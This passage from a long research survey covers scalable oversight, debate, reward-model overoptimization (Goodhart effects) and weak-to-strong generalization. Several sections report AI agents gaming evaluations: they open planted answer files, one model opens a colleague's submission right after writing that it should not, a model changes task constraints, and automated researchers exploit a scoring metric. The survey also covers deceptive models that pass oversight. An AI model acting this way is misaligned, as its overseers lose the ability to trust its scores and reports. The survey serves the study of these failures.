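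Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one stronger still. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose the strongest system is 800 points more capable overall than the trusted model, each point of general capability adds a point of skill in either role, and the game favours guards enough that these two would play each other evenly. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each step succeeds 10 times in 11, and the whole chain 83% of the time. The best chain has five steps and succeeds about 88% of the time. If the game favours neither side, direct oversight succeeds only 1% of the time, and adding steps lowers the success rate further.

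Using the slopes they measured and the best number of steps, they estimated the chance of success across a 400-point gap in general capability at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the sabotage game and 9.4% for the escape. The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The chances fall further for larger gaps.

This is the closest that work on scalable oversight comes to a theory of successors, but it skips the difficulty that occupied MIRI. In the calculation, a model that passes one round of oversight becomes a trusted guard in the next, although passing doesn't establish that the model shares the guard's aims. Engels and colleagues also warn that errors at different steps may not be independent, and that they instructed their models to deceive, which may differ from deception that arises in training.

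### Results from 2026

Recent experiments have mostly tested when an opponent helps a judge who can already see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a critic model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the solver alone in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two.

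The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. When the critic didn't help, judges treated the objection as one more opinion to summarize and checked less than they had without a critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are few. A program could also check every answer in these tasks, which is not true of the questions that most need oversight.

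Debate may not be the most helpful format for a very weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared it with a cooperative format in which the two advisers work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. Weak judges apparently find an agreed, step-by-step resolution easier to check than two clever opposing arguments. But advisers who cooperate may also agree on a falsehood, which is why Irving and colleagues kept debate strictly competitive.

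Some research has also examined the 2018 worry about human bias. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people can move towards the truth after a debate despite their earlier beliefs, but weaker AI judges do not. This is encouraging for human trustors, but it is a reason for caution about the many experiments that use AI models in their place. Results also vary between AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

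*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuasion without an opponent. When people were unsure of an answer, AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth, and people rarely were. This makes it very important that the opponent in a debate is competent and really is opposed.

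Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, still describes the case for debate as mainly theoretical and concludes that it is too early to rank debate against other oversight methods for systems in use.

### Good answers and good goals

Even if debate worked perfectly and the judge rewarded every true answer and no false one, this might not be enough. Tallinn and Ngo explain in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that training on a correct reward may still produce a system with some other goal that happened to go along with reward. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who care directly about food and sex. Training could likewise produce a debater that values winning rather than honesty. Demski's point about wireheading applies here too, since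 feedback on answers would not reveal the difference as long as honesty wins.

Tallinn and Ngo propose building delegates, which try to do only what their users intend within the task at hand, while people monitor them. They advise against building systems that pursue a person's ideal values, because such a system might believe it understood those values better than the person did, and so hide information or disobey instructions. Using delegates makes the problem of specifying values much smaller, but if a user is as confused as Demski and Garrabrant's toddler, the delegate will carry out confused instructions.

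Oversight methods likewise take the human's judgement as the standard of success. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists choosing the right standard and checking that a method meets it among the basic difficulties of scalable oversight, since people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for it. It also asks what overseers should do if a system trained this way seems to them to be misbehaving. They may have found a fault, or the system's judgement may be better than theirs in that case. Under Total Trust, they should defer if they expect the system's judgement to serve them at least as well as their own. But much of their evidence for expecting that would be the verdicts of human judges like themselves.

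## Measuring how learned proxies fail, from 2022

Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every answer a model gives in training. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is a proxy for what people want. If researchers have some way to measure the goal itself, they can increase optimization against the proxy step by step and observe how the goal is affected.

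### A model in place of the human

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human judgement by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the true goal. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. This let them optimize answers against a small model and score them with the gold model at every stage.

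They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probability $P(x)$ of each output after optimization with its probability $Q(x)$ before:

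$$D_{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For best-of-*n* sampling this works out at $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the following curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

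For illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and let the proxy score rise by 1.25 for each unit of $d$:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 3.04 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

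The true score peaks at 148 answers. By 24 million answers it has fallen back to its starting value, although the proxy score has doubled since the peak. Results for single questions are more erratic than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among the first 10 answers, but a description of a tornado highest among the first 100.

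### Matching the curve to the four types

Gao and colleagues match the terms of their curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four types. Normally distributed error alone (regressional Goodhart) would never make the true score fall, so they attribute only the gap between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to it. They attribute most of the $\beta$ term, and therefore the decline in the true score, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy learned from. In the table, the proxy overstates the true score by 1.5 at the peak (0.5 regressional, 1 extremal) and by 5 in the last row (1 regressional, 4 extremal).

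They expected causal Goodhart to look the same as regressional in their data. If informative answers tend to be long and the proxy learns to reward length, selecting for length produces long answers that are no more informative. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they warned that the curves might break down once models could.

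This matching is an interpretation, since no experiment isolated one type from the others. A commenter in the online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* doubted that the terms measure Goodhart effects at all. The decline is solid evidence of something worse than well-behaved noise, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable optimizer did not overshoot sooner, though they tested only two sizes. Penalizing KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping training early. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that training in $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the true score.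 Fresh reward models would reduce the extremal part but not the regressional part.

They found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ human comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

so any KL budget beyond about $\log M$ is wasted or harmful. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak true score closely, although plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The proof treats the value of each possible answer as independent of the others, which real answers are not. Still, it gives a reason to think that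 what the trustor has managed to convey limits how much optimization is worth doing, however capable the trustee is.

### When optimization gains nothing

This kind of training often includes a KL penalty, on the theory that a model that stays close to its starting point cannot go far wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this theory fails if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

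Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new model copies the original 9,999 times in 10,000. The remaining time, it gives an output whose error exceeds a million, which the original would do once in $10^{18}$ tries. The average proxy score rises by at least 100. The KL divergence is only

$$0.0001 \times \log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.003$$

which is far less than the 0.19 it costs to pick the better of two answers. Almost every answer is the same as before, so the true value hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed with a variance of 1, the same trick would cost a KL divergence of about 50 million.

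When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore tried to measure the tails of two public reward models. The scores of ordinary outputs looked light-tailed. They also searched for outputs with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of about 0.02.

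But then the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because errors depend on true value. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose that true value is normal with variance 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad options exactly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to any option whose value lies between −1 and 1. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling option with a large positive error, and the average value of the winners stays below 1 however hard one selects. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero for every option, so these properties do not guarantee safety. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* constructs a worse case, in which large errors mostly accompany low true values and hard selection drives true value to its minimum, not just back to its average.

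### Stopping before the turn

The decline also occurs without language models or a learned reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained agents in many small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs.

Their explanation is geometric. Optimizing a proxy can raise the true reward until the optimization reaches a limit, and can then lower the true reward by moving along that limit. Suppose a robot has 8 hours available each day and spends 2 on dishes and 2 on floors. The true reward is 3 for each hour on dishes and 4 for each hour on floors, but the proxy counts only dishes. Training first fills the 4 idle hours with dishes, which raises the true reward from 14 to 26. After that, the proxy can rise only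 if the robot takes hours from the floors. When the robot spends all 8 hours on dishes, the true reward is 24.

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to work out when to stop training. Each reward is an arrow with one component per activity. The proxy is (1, 0) and the true reward is (3, 4), so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. If the trustor knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop once the proxy gains less than $\sin\theta$ times the proxy arrow's length for each unit of distance moved. Here that threshold is 0.8. Filling idle time gains 1 per unit, which is above the threshold. Swapping an hour of floors for an hour of dishes gains 1 over a distance of 1.41, or 0.71 per unit, so training stops at 6 and 2.

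In the experiments this rule always prevented the fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to guard against every true reward within the angle, and for most of them continuing would have been better. If the robot's true reward were 4 for dishes and 3 for floors, a trustor who knew only the 53-degree limit would stop at 30 when 32 was available. If the limit is too small, the rule may offer no protection. As with the quantilizer, the trustor has to supply a number for how wrong its own proxy is.

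### Reward hacking in current systems

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in newer methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, and correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

In another popular method, one language model grades another's answers against a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model this way on medical questions, with a weaker grader as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold standard. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 before declining, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Criteria such as "well-organized"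 repeat across many questions, so a model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can earn those points whatever the answer contains. Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria at each step reduced the science decline to 16.4 points. The gold grader is itself a language model, and Yang and colleagues concede that its errors might change as the trained model does.

Training on a learned proxy can reduce accuracy quickly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test cases dropped from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45 of 476, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, 141 of 320 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. This is a fairly pure case of causal Goodhart, because training increased the features of a good legal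 answer without the reasoning that normally produces them.

Agents that can use tools have more direct ways to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents hard tasks and planted a way to cheat in most of them. In one task, agents had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the coordinates were in a file they could find. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

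*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured much lower rates on other tasks, from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares the 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. It treats the difference as suggestive evidence about one family of models and does not infer a general effect of scale.

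### Which types have appeared, and in what order

The evidence is most direct for adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues did not expect to see in 2022. An agent that opens the answer file is deliberately making its score a worse guide to its work, and researchers can read the log. Causal Goodhart is almost as visible, in answers that become longer and include more citations but are less accurate. Researchers have repeatedly observed the decline that extremal Goodhart predicts, but they infer its cause, and errors that depend on true value would produce a similar curve. Regressional Goodhart is also an inference. Proxies overstate quality nearly everywhere, but nobody has separated out how much of the overstatement is due to pure noise.

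Demski and Garrabrant predicted that proxy failures would appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, and the evidence best supports placing adversarial failure last. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than later models did, and cheated less often even when they found one. Access matters as well as ability, since a system that only writes text cannot open an answer file. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate of cheating, so cheating does not simply rise with capability.

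The first three types overlap within a single training run, so they do not form a neat sequence. The legal model's accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of its training, when the model had barely changed by the usual measure. A trustor therefore cannot count on seeing the mild failures first.

The cheating agents also differ from the adversary that Demski and Garrabrant had in mind, which behaves well during a test in order to be chosen. Agents that voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty cheated no less often than the others. The more dangerous kind of program would leave the planted file alone and therefore get an excellent score on CheatBench.

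## Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels, from 2023

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the labels used to train each reward model were correct by definition. A trustor who needs help from something more capable will get some labels wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues asked how much a strong model can learn from such imperfect labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

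The debate and amplification methods of 2018 try to improve the supervisor's judgement. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, left it as it was and looked at whether the stronger system would go beyond it. They cite Demski and Garrabrant's 2019 article among earlier work that confronted the problem directly, but mainly through theory and toy examples. For their own experiments, they put a small model in the human's place:

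1. They train a small model on correct answers to a task and have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, estimates the best the large model can do.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

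$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

One reason to expect a positive PGR is that the large model has already learned a great deal from its training text. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked for. If so, the supervisor only has to show it which task to do and doesn't need to teach it how.

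### The 2023 results

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Intermediate models |
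| Predicting which chat answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences |

The confidence loss is an extra training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the work, emphasized that the student could solve hard problems that the small model had failed.

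For chess, the small model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained an even larger one. This replaces one large capability gap with several small ones, as does the chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues later studied. The method helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on chat preferences.

The chat result matters most for delegation because reward models are trained to predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

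### Why a student can beat its teacher

The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data, a flexible enough student should reproduce them perfectly, which would give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. Any gain therefore depends on the student failing to fit some of the teacher's mistakes.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this precise for tasks where the answer is a number. They call the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels the misfit, and prove that

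$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

Suppose a teacher prices large houses 1 unit too high and small ones 1 unit too low. It also adds 2 units to the price of any house with a green door and subtracts 2 from the rest. If half the houses are large, and half of each size have green doors, the teacher's average squared error is 5. The student's internal representation encodes a house's size but not its door colour, so its best fit to the teacher's labels is the average label for each size. Averaging cancels the door errors but leaves the size errors. The student's average squared error is therefore 1, and its misfit, the average squared difference between its prices and the teacher's, is 4.

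The proof is geometric. From the set of pricing rules the student can represent, training picks the one closest to the teacher's labels. If the true rule is also in that set, and the set is convex (any blend of two rules in it is also in it), then the lines from the student's rule to the teacher's and to the true one meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The convexity condition holds when training adjusts only a network's final linear layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, with a small extra error term when the set is not convex.

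The other condition is again realizability, but for the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that such analyses often assume it without explaining why the student usually has to be larger than the teacher.

The trustor may also be unable to check this condition. Suppose buyers really do pay more for green doors, exactly as the teacher's prices imply. The labels, the student and the misfit are the same as before, but now the teacher's error is 1 and the student's is 5. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that unlabelled examples, however many, cannot in general show which situation one is in. Correct answers can, and a trustor may not need many. So a student's disagreement with its supervisor is not in itself evidence of improvement, and a trustor with no correct answers cannot tell whether the student has improved on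 its supervisor.

Li and Cai also show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If the house teacher's size mistakes were 2 and its door mistakes 1, its own error would still be 5, but the student's would be 4 instead of 1. In one of their examples, the weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error can exceed 5 because the student may also be unable to represent part of the truth, which adds error however good the labels are.

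*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the effect for classification by the student's tendency to treat similar examples alike. Suppose a crude rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". It gets "an incredible waste of money" wrong and "a horrible waste of money" right. A student that treats similar reviews alike cannot copy the mistake without also getting the second review wrong, which lowers its accuracy on the labels. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words and copy the rule exactly, mistakes included. In the paper's comparison, a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation did better than the rule.

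Burns and colleagues had already tested whether the type of mistake mattered. In one experiment, each supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. In another, they randomly corrupted correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as those supervisors. The student then did much better than its labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn.

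Mistakes from a real small model fall between these extremes. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on chat preferences often rose and then fell within its first pass through the data, much as the true score does when a model optimizes a learned reward. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.05 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised Burns and colleagues because larger models have more capacity to copy.

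Theorists still disagree about the main reason a student can outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three existing explanations: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training includes stronger or different regularization (penalties that discourage complicated solutions), or it stops training before absorbing the teacher's errors. The paper then studies a student that fits the same class of models as its teacher and is trained to convergence, and examines the role of the number of examples the teacher labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows how large the gain can be in a simple two-layer network. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces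 the student's a hundredfold. In other cases, the student does not improve on the teacher.

### Newer methods, 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods try to discard the teacher's bad labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its labels is correct, and then train the student only on the labels that score highest. With a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions was:

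| Model | Accuracy (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 0 |
| Student before any training on the task | 79.4 | 0.78 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0 | 0.97 |
| Student trained on the most trusted weak labels | 87.1 | 1.00 |
| Student trained on correct answers | 87.0 | 1 |

I calculated the PGR column from the accuracies reported by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score. On their measure, recovery is 87% with random weak labels and 101% with trusted ones. Their measure is more informative here because the student has a PGR of 0.78 before seeing any labels. A high PGR on a familiar benchmark may therefore be a poor measure of what the supervisor contributed.

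The trust network must be trained on correct answers, but they can come from a different task. It worked when trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and used on another, but did worse when moved between different kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method suits a trustor who can check some cases and wants help with harder ones of the same kind.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried removing the supervisor in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They searched for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and that the model finds easy to predict from each other. If the model can guess each label from the rest, the labels probably reflect a single concept that it already has. Training on these labels matched training on correct answers for judging solutions to maths problems and spotting common misconceptions. The method guessed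 whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people.

They also built a task on which the method had to fail. They supposed that someone likes poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because what it had learned about good poems gave no indication of this person's taste. So a trustor with unusual goals still has to convey them somehow.

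The concept that is easiest for the model to predict may also be the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, most methods picked out political leaning instead. They also tried training sets with very few wrong examples, and questions that have no definite answer. None of the methods, including those that learn from easy labelled examples, was reliable on any of these problems.

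*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines why different models' mistakes are becoming more similar. This trend could make weak-to-strong training less effective, because a student gains by not sharing its teacher's mistakes.

### AI systems that search for better methods

In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, looked for better training methods by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They measured success by the PGR. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which chat answer people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars.

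One of the paper's best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a pattern that separates the better answer from the worse one, and gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with it. It then adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two options swap places. Much of the signal comes from the student's representation, so the student determines what counts as a better answer more than the teacher does.

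Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests this may be because the trial was early and tested only one idea, and notes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

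The agents also gamed the PGR. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could learn a correct label by changing one answer and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected. But unlimited submissions also let honest agents tune their methods to the test data, so the results on maths and coding are better evidence than the 0.97.

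This was possible because somebody had the correct answers and could score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set similar agents to work on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery. The best agents outperformed 28 experienced human researchers. The paper contrasts these problems with ones that are hard to supervise, including scalable oversight itself. Weak-to-strong training is easy to score in the laboratory, but a person supervising a superhuman system would have no correct answers to check against.

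### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues identified two ways in which their experiments might be easier than supervising a superhuman model.

Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than the students in the experiments imitated those of a small model. The students had no particular practice at predicting what a small model would get wrong. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people get wrong, so the simplest way for them to fit human labels may be to predict what the labeller would say. The Alignment Research Center's example of the guarded diamond has the same problem.

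To see how much imitating the supervisor could hurt, Burns and colleagues made it trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to each question. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

The other difference is that a superhuman model's knowledge may be harder to draw out. The GPT-4 models were trained on text by people who could do most of the test tasks, so the relevant skills were close to what was in their training data. Nobody will have written down superhuman knowledge. A model might acquire it by other means and hold it in a form that a few labels do not easily bring out.

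In a more encouraging experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for stronger vision models that had learned from images without any labels. These models recovered about half of the gap between AlexNet's performance and what they achieve when trained on correct labels (a PGR of about 0.5), so a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that a student gained without labels. Still, the categories were ordinary ones, such as kinds of animal, which people can check.

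### What these experiments leave out

Weak-to-strong experiments are a good test of whether a trustor can draw out abilities it lacks, which is one part of robust delegation. They measure this directly with the performance gap recovered (PGR), which ranges from almost none to almost all of the gap, depending on the task, the models and the kind of mistakes the trustor makes.

Burns and colleagues do not test what happens when the trustor cannot state its goals. Each of their tasks has an answer key, and the supervisor makes a mistake when its label doesn't match the key. Demski and Garrabrant's toddler has no such key, so nobody could train a strong ceiling for it, and the gap to recover would be undefined. Burns and colleagues say their plan assumes people need not solve hard philosophical questions about human values first. They hope to align a system just capable enough to do alignment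 research, then use it to align more capable ones. They suggest this might mean bridging a gap of at most a factor of ten thousand in effective computing power.

The 2023 experiments also stopped before the step where proxies usually fail. They measured how accurately a student predicted preferences, but did not train another model to get high scores from the student. An accurate student could still have flaws that such training would expose.

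Finally, Burns and colleagues assume that the trustee, a pretrained model, will be highly intelligent but will have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive. Without that assumption, a high PGR could also come from an adversary of the kind Demski and Garrabrant describe, which does well on a test in order to be chosen.

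## Self-trust without proof: probabilistic tiling results up to 2026

Unlike the student model in a weak-to-strong experiment, an agent that can rewrite itself needs a reason to keep the properties its makers care about. Formal proof was a poor source of such reasons because of the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a consistent proof-based agent from trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities.

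The proof of the theorem requires a system to know exactly what it proves, and even a tiny imprecision is enough to block it. A probabilistic reasoner knows its own credences only approximately. If its credence in a claim is at least 0.9, it can be almost certain that this credence is above 0.899, or above 0.89999, but not that it is at least 0.9.

The theorem's conclusion fails as well. Let $F$ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, which the reasoner can disprove. The reasoner knows that it gives a credence close to 1 to whatever it proves, and that its credences in $F$ and not-$F$ add up to 1, so it can prove that its credence in $F$ is below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if my credence in $F$ is at least 0.9, then $F$ is true", because the condition is false. Löb's theorem would then let it conclude that $F$ is true, although it has disproved $F$. A consistent proof-based agent cannot make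 the same argument, because it cannot prove that it will never prove $F$.

Losing the theorem is a problem for programs that rely on it to cooperate with copies of themselves. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* tries to recover this kind of cooperation using a result of Payor's. For example, two agents with the same credences might each cooperate if they are at least 90% confident that "if we are 90% confident that we will both cooperate, then we will."

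1. If both cooperate, the sentence is true. Their credence in the sentence is therefore at least as high as their credence in cooperation.
2. So if they are 90% confident of cooperation, they are 90% confident of the sentence, and they cooperate.
3. Step 2 is a proof of the sentence. They are therefore confident of it, and they cooperate.

The agents never need precise knowledge of their own credences. The post leaves open whether its assumptions about self-referential credences are consistent with all the usual laws of probability.

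### Logical induction

Avoiding the obstacle did not give an agent a positive reason to trust itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an agent a reason to trust its beliefs. It describes reasoners, called logical inductors, whose credences work like market prices. Each day a logical inductor prices shares in mathematical statements between zero and one dollar, and a share pays a dollar if its statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow mechanical process keeps proving theorems. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited sum.

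Suppose a fast program prints a stream of theorems whose proofs are extremely long. If a logical inductor kept their prices low, a trader could get rich by buying each theorem and waiting for its proof, so the prices must approach a dollar long before the proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them. A logical inductor also learns to expect that ordinary arithmetic will produce no contradiction within any specified proof length, though it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent.

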